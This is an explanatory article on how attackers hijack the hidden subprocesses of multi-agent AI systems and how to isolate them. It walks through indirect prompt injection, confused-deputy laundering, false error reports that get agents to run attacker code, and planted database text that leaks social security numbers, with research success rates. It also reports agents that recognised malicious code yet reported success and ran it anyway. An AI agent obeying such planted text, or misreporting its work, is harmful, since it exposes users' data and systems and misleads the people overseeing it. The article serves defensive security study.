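# How attackers manipulate the hidden subprocesses of deployed AI systems, and how those processes can be isolated

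## What are the hidden subprocesses of an AI system?

An AI assistant that answers questions or does office work is seldom one program. Behind the text box there may be a language model that plans, other models that read documents or query a database, ordinary software that runs searches and sends mail, and filters that check the traffic. A hidden subprocess is any part of such a system that works between the user's request and the final answer and whose exchanges the user does not normally see. "Hidden" here means unseen by the user, or by the system's other parts, and does not imply deliberate concealment. The intermediate text is usually left out because it is long and most people want only the answer.

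These subprocesses matter to security because they pass each other text in plain language, and some of it comes from web pages, emails and attachments written by strangers. An attacker who gets the right words into that text may change what the system does next, and the user may see no sign of it.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's June 2025 engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads, decides what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and decides again.

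A language model can only produce text, so the loop relies on ordinary code to run tools. Willison (2025) describes the common arrangement in *Prompt injection*, a long-running series of posts. The developer instructs the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever the task requires a tool, such as a mail search. A program scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The loop stops when the model writes an answer with no tool request.

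A model's context is all the text it receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the history, the user's request and the tool results so far. The model keeps no other information about the task between steps. So if a stranger's text enters the context at step two, it is still there at step nine unless something has removed it.

Larger systems divide work among several agents. An orchestrator agent splits a task, hands the pieces to sub-agents and combines their reports. Each sub-agent normally has its own context.

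### One request, step by step

Suppose a firm gives its accounts staff an office assistant with four agents. An orchestrator takes requests, a document reader opens attachments, a database agent queries the firm's supplier and order records, and a mail sender sends email from the user's account. A clerk uploads a supplier's PDF invoice and asks for a summary.

| Step | Part at work | What enters its context | What it returns | What the clerk sees |
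|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Developer's instructions, descriptions of the three sub-agents, the clerk's request | A task for the document reader | "Reading document" |
| 2 | Document reader | Its own instructions, the task, the full text of the PDF | Supplier, amount, due date and a short digest | Nothing new |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Everything from step 1, plus the reader's report | A question for the database agent: does an order match this invoice? | Nothing new |
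| 4 | Database agent | Its own instructions, the question, the rows that the query brings back | An order number and the approved amount | Nothing new |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Everything from step 3, plus the database agent's report | The final answer | A summary of four sentences |

The orchestrator doesn't call the mail sender in this run, but it could have at any of its turns, because the developer connected the mail sender for other requests. If the orchestrator had called it, the mail sender's context would have contained a recipient, a subject and a message, and it would have returned a note that the mail had been sent. The clerk might or might not have seen a line about it.

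In step 2, the document reader receives all the text in the file, which can include white letters on a white page or type too small for anyone to notice. A clerk who opens the same invoice may not see everything the reader receives. The orchestrator receives only the reader's account of the invoice and has nothing to check it against.

Real products have the same structure with more components. In the research feature that Anthropic describes, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it to memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The lead agent then starts sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, each with a separate context and its own searches to run. They return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more. At the end, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources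 before the user receives it. Anthropic estimates that such multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, which gives a rough idea of how much text the user never sees. When users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing of the system's steps.

Several other parts turn up often enough to need names:

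- A memory store keeps notes from one step or session for use in a later one. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts the live conversation itself as one form of memory, alongside short-term stores, long-term stores and learned habits of tool use.
- A summariser shortens a context that has grown too long, and so settles what the next step will contain.
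- A router picks which model or agent handles a request.
- A filter model reads inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous.
- A code sandbox is a restricted environment in which the system runs programs that a model has written.
- Hidden reasoning is the working text that many models produce before the reply meant for the user.

Tools may also come from outside companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

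### Why outside text can act as a command

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both in one stream of tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers try to restore this separation with role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the system's developer, the user, the model or a tool. Training then teaches the model to rank those roles, so that it should use a tool's output as information and not follow instructions in it. The provider controls the tags, but nothing outside the model enforces the ranking, so whether the model follows it depends on how well the training worked.

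*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that security engineers' usual comparison between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it never executes the input. David C writes that language models have no equivalent, because underneath there is "only ever 'next token'". On this view, training and tagging impose a distinction between "instruction" and "data" on a technology that has none, and the problem may never be completely fixed. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls the failure "instruction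 boundary collapse" and traces it to the same practice of merging many sources into one context.

Ye and colleagues looked for the collapse inside models. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied it to text written in the style of a user but tagged as tool output. If the tag had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have found almost no sign of a user. In three of the models, it instead put the probability of "user" between 79 and 88 per cent, which means the text's style, which an attacker controls, outweighed its tag.

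A classifier like this shows what an observer can read from a model's activations, which may not be what drives the model's behaviour. A second result is more directly relevant to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. The rise is steep, but it is still a correlation.

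This effect can occur without an attacker. Willison describes a developer who built a question-answering demo on the documentation for one of Willison's software tools. When the developer asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil. The search step had found nothing relevant and had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that instructed a model to play a witty gerbil.

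### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks that work because an application combines trusted instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. In direct prompt injection, a malicious user types instructions to override the developer's. Willison's stock example is a translation program that consists of a single instruction followed by whatever the user enters. A user who enters a new instruction gets a poem about pirates instead of a translation, which does little harm.

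In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the system later reads on behalf of an innocent user. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the office assistant, a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice is attempting indirect injection, even without an account, whereas a clerk who tries to get the orchestrator to ignore the developer's rules is attempting direct injection.

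Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when assistants connected to search engines and mailboxes were just appearing. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI models with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one test, an email containing injected instructions made the assistant forward those instructions to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant saved the injected text to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, which brought the injection back.

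The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They could steer it with instructions placed in a part of the page's code that the browser does not display. In one session, a researcher posed as a journalist, and over several turns the chatbot got the researcher to reveal a name, then urged them to follow a link. The instructions set that goal without saying how to reach it. Bing Chat accepted text from a page that would have made it end the session if a user had typed it. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was harder to steer because the injections were much less effective inside larger programs.

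These examples are now historical. Greshake and colleagues gave worked examples but no success rates, and they ran the email attack only on their own mock-up. They showed that the attack route exists and that an attacker can use it without access to the model.

Jailbreaking has a different aim, which is to get a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it, for instance by coaxing out instructions for a weapon. It doesn't require a developer's application to subvert or a third party to harm. It overlaps with prompt injection because many developers write some of their product's safety rules into the prompt, where an injection can override them. The terms are also used inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's and MITRE's, list jailbreaking under prompt injection.

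Willison has a good practical reason for keeping the terms apart. A filter trained on jailbreaks learns to detect requests for forbidden things. It can miss a request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address, because nothing in that request is forbidden. The request would be routine if the user wrote it, but it is an attack if a third party did.

### The confused deputy

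Computer security called this situation the "confused deputy" problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and chose it for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

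The compiler used its own right to access that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to separate what each had entrusted to it.

The obvious fixes failed. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning access to the whole directory would have blocked people with legitimate reasons to use it. The staff added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a token for its statistics file and use one supplied by the customer for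 the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no token for it to supply.

The office assistant can be misused in the same way as the compiler, because it can read the firm's database and send mail from the clerk's account, while the supplier can do neither. Suppose the invoice contains a hidden request to send other suppliers' bank details to an outside address. If the attack works at every stage, the document reader includes the request in its report, the orchestrator treats it as part of the job, and the database agent and mail sender carry it out because their instructions come from the orchestrator. Each part stays within its permissions, and the clerk gets a correct summary of the invoice. The hidden text has also changed which agent runs next, which researchers call control-flow hijacking.

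David C argues that engineers can fix a classic confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they should limit the damage its confusion can do. This seems right about the model. Still, Hardy's remedy changed the authority the compiler held rather than making the compiler harder to fool, and a developer can change an assistant's authority in the same way.

### Trust boundaries, least privilege and attack success rate

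A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other. Most developers would notice that the invoice crosses one when it enters the document reader's context. The reader's report crosses another on its way to the orchestrator, which is easier to miss because the report comes from inside the system, even though it is based on material from an outsider. Chu finds the same mistake across the literature. Agents are supposed to rank the developer first, then the company running the system, then the user, and the outside environment last. But tool results usually go back into the context with no mark of their origin, and most implementations treat them as trustworthy.

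Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. Xu and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and observe that agents often hold broad, long-lived permissions well beyond what any single task needs. For example, an agent asked for a summary needs access to one document and perhaps one row of the order table, but not to the mail sender.

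Researchers compare attacks and defences using the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a concrete, stated goal. Ye and colleagues, for example, asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid an instruction to upload a file of secrets from the agent's machine. An attack counted as a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Across 100 attacks, the rate was 26 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and between 0 and 2 per cent for the other models. When the researchers added a passage to the page that imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent for every model.

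The success rate therefore depends on both the attack and the system, and a rate near zero may mean only that the attack was poorly worded. A low rate is also misleading when an attacker can keep trying. A supplier who hides an attack in a weekly invoice makes about a hundred attempts in two years. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

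## Who can reach them, and by what route?

The supplier who sends the weekly invoice has no account on the office assistant and never sees its agents working. The clerk has an account, and the firm's administrator can rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. An attacker in each position would reach a different hidden part first and have to get past different defences.

Researchers classify attackers slightly differently, and three papers from 2026 together give five distinct positions. *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents that use tools, separates ordinary users, malicious content providers and insiders. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* separates people who write what an agent reads from people who build the components it uses. *Taming OpenClaw* adds the malicious tenant, a customer on shared infrastructure who tries to break out of their compartment.

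| Attacker | What they control | What they are likely to know | Hidden part they reach first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user with an account | Their own requests and uploads, and sometimes the structure of the request | How the product behaves, which they can test at leisure | The orchestrator, or the code that runs its loop |
| Author of content the system will read | A web page, email, document or support ticket | Often only that some agent may read it | The sub-agent that reads or searches |
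| Supplier of a tool or add-on | The component's description and results, and often code that runs inside the system | The interface, and whatever requests the component receives | Any agent that loads the component |
| Another customer on shared infrastructure | Their own account and sandbox | The platform, as seen from their own compartment | The code sandbox, or shared memory and storage |
| Insider | Settings, prompts, credentials, stored documents, perhaps the model | Most of the design | Any part |

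The content author has the least control over the system but the widest reach. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes an adversary who "controls content, not code", and counts a message passed from one agent to another as content. One poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026).

Suppliers have more ways to attack. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* lists components such as tools, MCP servers, skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task) and ready-made definitions of sub-agents. Community contributors write most of these components. According to *Taming OpenClaw*, a hostile plugin may also run its own code when the system starts up, before any model has read any input.

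There is less evidence about tenants. At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Simcha Kosman demonstrated a covert channel between ChatGPT's code sandboxes, though OpenAI disputed parts of the account. Wysopal, a long-standing reviewer for the conference, says in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that the work chained several weaknesses in the environment around the model.

Insiders can have very different levels of access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes someone at the cloud provider or the developer's firm who can alter configuration files or the model itself. Much less access may be enough. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers needed only a single edit permission on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. Threat models often leave insiders out.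 *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, for example, assumes that users, agent vendors and model providers are honest.

One of the six kinds of actor Chu lists is a peer agent. No human attacker starts as one, but once the supplier's text has hijacked the document reader, the orchestrator receives input from a hostile agent with a legitimate place in the system. This route matters because the agents behind the front one may never receive input directly from a user. In the systems that *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) studies, they work only from what the front agent passes on.

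Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. Chu grades this knowledge from black-box (the attacker sees only inputs and outputs) through grey-box (they know the architecture but not the model's weights) to white-box (they have full access). Most attacks in this field assume something near black-box access, but the OMNI-LEAK experiments on teams of agents found that attackers need little inside knowledge.

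### What makes a hidden part worth attacking

Access alone doesn't make a part useful to an attacker. Four conditions do:

1. Outside data reaches it, directly or through another part.
2. Other parts trust its output.
3. It holds authority, or can call on a part that does.
4. Nobody sees the exchange.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* gives as examples of authority a payment key, a mailbox, access to customer records and the ability to send requests across the internet. It places the tools and the code that runs them inside the application's trust boundary, and the model outside it as an untrusted component that processes text an attacker may have written.

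A part can meet the third condition without holding any authority itself. The document reader in the office assistant can't send mail, but it reports to an orchestrator that can have mail sent, and that may be enough. A summariser may have no tools at all, yet it writes the context the next step works from. The database agent does hold authority, but a supplier's words reach it only if the orchestrator repeats them or if they are already in the supplier's database entry. A developer who checks each part separately could therefore approve all three.

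The fourth condition mostly affects how long an attack lasts, since a quick attack can succeed in full view. Visibility is also hard to achieve. Wysopal describes an internal test at the games company Roblox in which a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue got the coding agent Claude Code to upload credentials to a public repository. The company's security software recorded this as a normal process making a normal network request.

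The four conditions resemble Willison's "lethal trifecta" of exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally. Brodt and colleagues use the trifecta as their test for data theft. It is a good quick check on a whole application, but it doesn't show which part an attacker would target. It also covers only theft, so an assistant that can delete records but can't send anything out would pass.

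### A user who skipped the model

In August 2026, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a flaw that a malicious user could exploit without using clever instructions to persuade the AI system.

AgentCore is the AWS service for building and running agents, and its harness is a ready-made agent loop. The customer picks a model and tools, and an application sends requests to the loop. Each request carries messages, which can contain structured blocks as well as text. A tool-use block, which normally only the model writes, names a tool and the arguments to run it with.

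AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that a caller could write the tool-use block instead of the model. If the most recent message in a request contained such a block, the loop could run the tool the caller named, with the caller's arguments, without calling the model.

trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a technical analysis of the flaw, traces the loop's behaviour to a legitimate mechanism for resuming paused work in Strands, the open-source toolkit underneath the harness. If a run stops just after the model has requested a tool, the loop can resume by running that tool. This is safe as long as only the toolkit writes the message history, but a caller who can also write to it can forge a request that looks exactly like a paused one.

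The mistake was in the loop's ordinary code, which checked whether the last message contained a tool-use block but not whether the model had written that block. The model received nothing, so better training or a filter on its input would have made no difference. In Hardy's terms, the loop was the confused deputy, a type of weakness that predates AI agents. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes of weakness also found in earlier computing systems.

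Because the flaw was in ordinary code, AWS could fix it by adding a check, whereas no comparable fix exists for prompt injection. The check rejects any tool-use block a caller puts in the final message, before the request reaches the loop. It was in place by 31 July 2026, and customers had nothing to install.

According to AWS, the attacker had to be an authenticated user and could run only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness, so a harness with no tools exposed nothing. trackr.live found no public record of anyone exploiting the flaw, but the flaw still scored 8.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Limiting the attacker to configured tools gives little protection when those tools are powerful. AWS's *Security and access controls* gives an example of a now-forbidden request that names a shell, a tool that runs whatever commands it receives. If the office assistant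 had the same flaw, the clerk could call the mail sender with any recipient and any text, bypassing the orchestrator's rules about when to send mail.

How much the attacker gained seems to depend on how the harness is deployed. According to the same AWS documentation, any caller who passes authentication can reach all the configured tools, so the model does not seem to be a security barrier when developers call their own harness. But when a firm puts a harness behind a public website, the model's instructions and filters may be most of what separates a stranger from the tools. AWS tells such firms to clean incoming requests themselves.

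AWS warns that if the firm's application forwards a caller's request unfiltered, the caller can point the harness at skills of their own choosing, which it treats as trusted. The caller can also change the model settings so that the harness sends its request, including session credentials, to an address they pick. AWS documents these as settings for the customer to lock down, so they have no vulnerability number, but they may be as useful to a malicious user as the flaw was.

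The repair also covers only the managed harness, so customers who run their own agent code on AgentCore's underlying runtime don't get the check. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* confirms that the toolkit's Python version still runs a tool when the last message contains a tool request, and advises developers to deny callers access to the history or strip out the tool-request blocks. Developers have to repeat the stripping, because removing one message can make an earlier tool request the last message. Stripping these blocks also doesn't prevent a subtler forgery, in which the attacker inserts a false tool result and the model reasons from it. Wysopal adds that a scanner can detect that a firm uses Strands but has no vulnerable version to flag, since the danger lies in how the firm's own application fills the history. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS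 Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported other problems with AgentCore.

Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, who found the flaw, presented it at Black Hat along with related flaws in Google and Vercel software. According to trackr.live, the Google attack required the ability to insert events into an agent's session history, while the Vercel attack required hostile code already running in the sandbox. A firm that had planned only for hostile users could have missed both attacks.

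### Routes through a team of agents

The AWS flaw let a user bypass the model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured what attackers can do through the model when several agents pass each other messages.

The test system analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five specialist agents, one each for retrieving company filings, running code, doing analysis, checking regulatory compliance and writing the output. Each agent was instructed to refuse unauthorised requests. The attacker controlled content that at least one agent would process, but did not control any of the agents. An attack counted as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

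Paul and Nandy sorted 14 attack methods into four categories and tried each method with 50 different texts. Direct injection through the user's input succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts. Instructions planted in tool output, such as a retrieved document or a reply from an outside service, succeeded most often, at 43 per cent.

Injection between agents succeeded in 31 per cent of cases. In this attack, one agent's output carries instructions to the next, or imitates the format of a system message so that the next agent trusts it more. A long reply can also push the orchestrator's original instructions out of its context. Filters at the edge of the system never inspect these messages, which is an example of the fourth condition.

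Cascades through the orchestrator succeeded 28 per cent of the time. These attacks exploit the orchestrator's coordinating role to harm the rest of the system, for instance by getting it to send compliance-sensitive work to the code agent, which has no compliance rules. Other cascades corrupt the combined result or keep a compromised job from ending. Paul and Nandy consider cascades the most damaging category per successful attack, because one bad agent makes the whole system fail.

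The order of these rates is more useful than their size, because the tests covered one small system with one kind of task. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024 and long since overtaken. For each method, the paper reports only the highest rate among the three. Different models could have produced the highest rates for different methods, so the 31 per cent may not describe any actual system. One rate is based on 200 attempts and the other on 150, so sampling error alone is six or seven points either way, and the gap between 31 and 28 is too small to be meaningful. However, the texts were fixed once the tests began, and an attacker who kept adapting them might do better.

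The figure for injection between agents is also ambiguous. Several of the methods it covers start from "a compromised agent", and the paper doesn't say whether the attempts included compromising that agent. If they did not, an outsider would need both steps to succeed. With success rates of 43 per cent for the planted document and 31 per cent for the onward message, the whole route would work about 13 per cent of the time, if the two steps are independent.

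In Paul and Nandy's study, planted documents worked on the retrieval agent 48 per cent of the time, while direct attacks on the orchestrator had the lowest success rates, between 16 and 22 per cent. An attacker would therefore do better to start with the retrieval agent. Paul and Nandy call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent because eight methods target it (their table shows nine), but that count doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

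### The stages of a longer attack

Each of those trials ended with a single forbidden action, whereas a patient attacker may want to stay in the system, or spread. Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide a full attack into seven stages adapted from the study of conventional network intrusions:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters a model's context, by direct or indirect injection.
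2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid. This is jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The text has the model work out which files, tools and other agents are within reach.
4. **Persistence.** The text settles in the system's memory, or in documents that it will retrieve again, and so survives the session.
5. **Command and control.** The system keeps fetching new instructions from a place that the attacker can edit.
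6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective.** The attacker gets what they came for, such as stolen data, a payment or the running of their own code.

Attackers who inject text can do their reconnaissance after entry, rather than before it as in a conventional intrusion, because the text can instruct the model to examine its surroundings. This helps explain why they can manage with so little inside knowledge. Someone who plants instructions in a web page doesn't need to know which assistant will open it, because the instructions can direct the model to identify the system it is running in.

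Few attacks need every stage. In Brodt and colleagues' model, attackers can skip or merge stages, except that command and control requires persistence. Jailbreaking is unnecessary when the model would carry out the injected request anyway. The invoice attack on the office assistant uses only initial access, lateral movement and actions on objective.

The paper applies the scheme to 36 published studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages. Of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026, 15 reached at least four. The abstract gives the total that reached four or more as "at least twenty-one", and the paper's breakdown by period adds up to 22. No attack went beyond five stages.

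Only two cases used prompts alone for command and control. In October 2024 a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check GitHub issues for new commands. In January 2026 an attack called Reprompt made Microsoft's Copilot fetch new prompts from an attacker's server. Other attackers who wanted lasting control used a prompt to get their own code running, then switched to conventional malware, which didn't need the model.

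The trend towards longer attacks is probably real, since an attack can't persist in an assistant without memory or spread from one that isn't connected to other systems. But the researchers selected the 36 cases from prominent ones, and many are demonstrations by people with an incentive to show something new, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Attacks with more stages also aren't necessarily more harmful. One of the latest cases, an attack on the workplace assistant Notion AI, took personnel data in three stages, starting from a single uploaded document.

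## How does one planted text take over a team of agents?

The supplier's invoice can set off the office assistant's mail sender only if the document reader's report changes what the orchestrator does next.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can take over a team of agents with one planted text, and names the attack control-flow hijacking.

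### How a status report changes the next step

The agents in a team send each other data, such as the amount on an invoice. They also send coordination messages, which Triedman and colleagues call metadata. These messages report, for example, that a task is finished, a file would not open, or a step needs a different agent. The orchestrator uses them to decide what happens next. Without them, a team would be much less useful because it couldn't recover from failures.

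Agents receive both data and coordination messages as text, and the document reader bases its status report on what it finds in the file. Someone who controls the file can therefore plant text that looks like a coordination message.

Triedman and colleagues describe a team as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C). A is the set of agents, and C is the set of connections between them. A run of the system produces an action trace, which lists each action in order, with each agent's output helping to decide which connection the system follows next. In the invoice example, a normal trace looks like this:

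orchestrator → document reader opens the invoice → orchestrator → database agent looks up the order → orchestrator → summary

After a successful attack it might look like this:

orchestrator → document reader opens the invoice → orchestrator → database agent fetches other suppliers' bank details → orchestrator → mail sender sends them out → summary

The traces are identical until the reader opens the invoice. A control-flow hijack is an input, d′, that makes the rest of the trace contain actions the attacker chose. The attack uses only agents and connections that the developer already built.

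The simplest attack in the paper uses a false error report:

1. A user asks the team to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment.
2. The orchestrator passes the job to a file-reading agent.
3. The file contains an imitation of an access error, which gives running the file as a program as the only way to see its contents. The attacker's program follows.
4. The file reader returns this text as the result of its attempt.
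5. The orchestrator now has a failed step and an apparent remedy, so it tells the code-running agent to run the file.
6. The program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

The file reader accurately reports what it found, but the orchestrator receives the text as one of its own agents' reports about a problem with the task, rather than as something a stranger wrote. Triedman and colleagues call this laundering and treat it as a case of Hardy's confused deputy. The file reader has no permission to run code, but the planted text can still cause code to run because the orchestrator trusts the file reader's reports.

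They also argue that control-flow hijacking is distinct from indirect prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents rather than a single agent's output. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations the security company released in July 2025, calls it a variant of prompt injection. That description seems more accurate, since the false error is still an instruction planted in content, although it is disguised as information about the task.

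### Results on the models of 2024

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents, and changed their default settings as little as possible. They ran AutoGen with three kinds of coordination. Magentic-One uses an orchestrator that keeps a written ledger of the task, Selector uses an orchestrator without a ledger, and Round Robin has the agents take turns in a fixed order.

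The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. The researchers wrote three styles of false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran every combination ten times. In the main test, the user asked the team to look at a web page containing instructions to download a malicious file. An attack counted as successful if the team ran the attacker's code.

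| Team | Attack through a web page, average across models | Older injection templates | User openly asks for the malicious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages are rough. The paper reports an average of 58 per cent for Round Robin, but its rates for the four models are 73, 100, 73 and 60 per cent, which have a simple mean of about 77 per cent. It doesn't explain the difference.

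GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time when a user openly asked for the malicious action, and it never carried the action out. But when the request came through the web page, teams built on the same model executed the code in 58 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the framework. The model's training to refuse harmful requests evidently gave little protection against a request that looked like routine troubleshooting.

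The comparison with older injections is weaker evidence because the older attacks came from three published templates, while the researchers designed the false errors for teams that read files and run code. The gap shows that wording and disguise matter a great deal, but not that ordinary injection would fail if an attacker put the same effort into it.

The Round Robin result also suggests that the attack can work without fooling an orchestrator. Planted text can still change what an agent does on its turn, even when the order of turns is fixed.

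The success rate also depended on how the attack was delivered. When a single web page contained both the false error and the program, the average success rate in AutoGen fell to about 20 per cent. A screenshot of the text, containing no machine-readable words, worked in 27 to 36 per cent of runs. The web attack succeeded against MetaGPT 45 per cent of the time, but a malicious local file succeeded only 3 per cent of the time.

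In some runs, one agent refused or noticed the danger, but the team carried on anyway. An AutoGen coding agent declined to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In a CrewAI run, the orchestrator noted that running the file might be unsafe and tried a safer method on a dummy file, but then found that the dummy was not what the user wanted, went back to the real file and ran the attack. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

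Triedman and colleagues don't count how often this happened, so these cases show only that it can. A plausible cause is that an orchestrator is meant to find another way when a step fails, and it can treat a refusal as another failed step unless the agent explains the refusal and the orchestrator takes the explanation into account.

Newer models have replaced all four that Triedman and colleagues tested, so the percentages don't apply to current products. Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit but gave no success rates. It also demonstrated additional routes. In one, the code-running agent could publish web pages that the web agent then visited, and the web agent could call the code-running agent again, so one hijack could lead to another. In another, a security check inspected everything that came from the web, but the planted instruction was in the link, which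 it didn't inspect.

### Stealing data through someone else's session

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in a team where an orchestrator worked with a database agent and a notification agent that could send email. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent had only the access rights of whoever was using the system, a safeguard that many demonstrations lack.

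This access control works against an attacker who logs in and asks for the private data. For a user without the right privileges, the database agent can't read the private table or even see that it exists, so no clever wording will help. The attacker instead puts the instructions where a more privileged colleague will come across them:

1. The attacker plants text in the public table, in a field for the name of a department.
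2. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department someone works in, and the database agent reads the planted text along with the answer.
3. The database agent, which now has the privileged user's rights, follows the text and retrieves the social security numbers.
4. Its report to the orchestrator includes the numbers and an instruction to send them to the attacker's address.
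5. The orchestrator passes the instruction on, and the notification agent sends the email.

The privileged user had the right to take every action in this chain. The access control checks whose session it is but cannot check who came up with the query.

Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten attack texts, one for an attacker who knew the database schema (the names and layout of its tables) and one for an attacker who didn't. With five user questions, three database sizes and ten repeats, this came to 3,000 runs for each model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers arrived at the attacker's address.

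The paper reports the expected number of queries per successful attack, which is the total number of runs divided by the number of successes, rounded up. A lower number is better for the attacker. The ranges below cover the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the schema | Attacker doesn't know the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
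| o4-mini | 500 for the smallest database; otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the schema adds little protection, which is fair for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But attacks on GPT-4.1 took two to three times as many queries when the attacker didn't know the schema. In a variant where users talked to the database agent directly, with no orchestrator, hiding the schema raised the number of queries per success against GPT-4.1 from 10–12 to 167–250. Secrecy slowed the attack but rarely stopped it, and even one success in 56 queries matters in a firm that runs hundreds a day.

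The result for o4-mini amounts to one leak in 3,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 had none, and it often flagged the planted text as suspicious. But Sonnet 4 did much worse when Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and changed the attacker's goal. The attacker now used the planted text to try to get the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. When the attacker knew the schema, Sonnet 4 did this about once every 9 to 12 queries with an orchestrator, and once every 10 to 15 without one.

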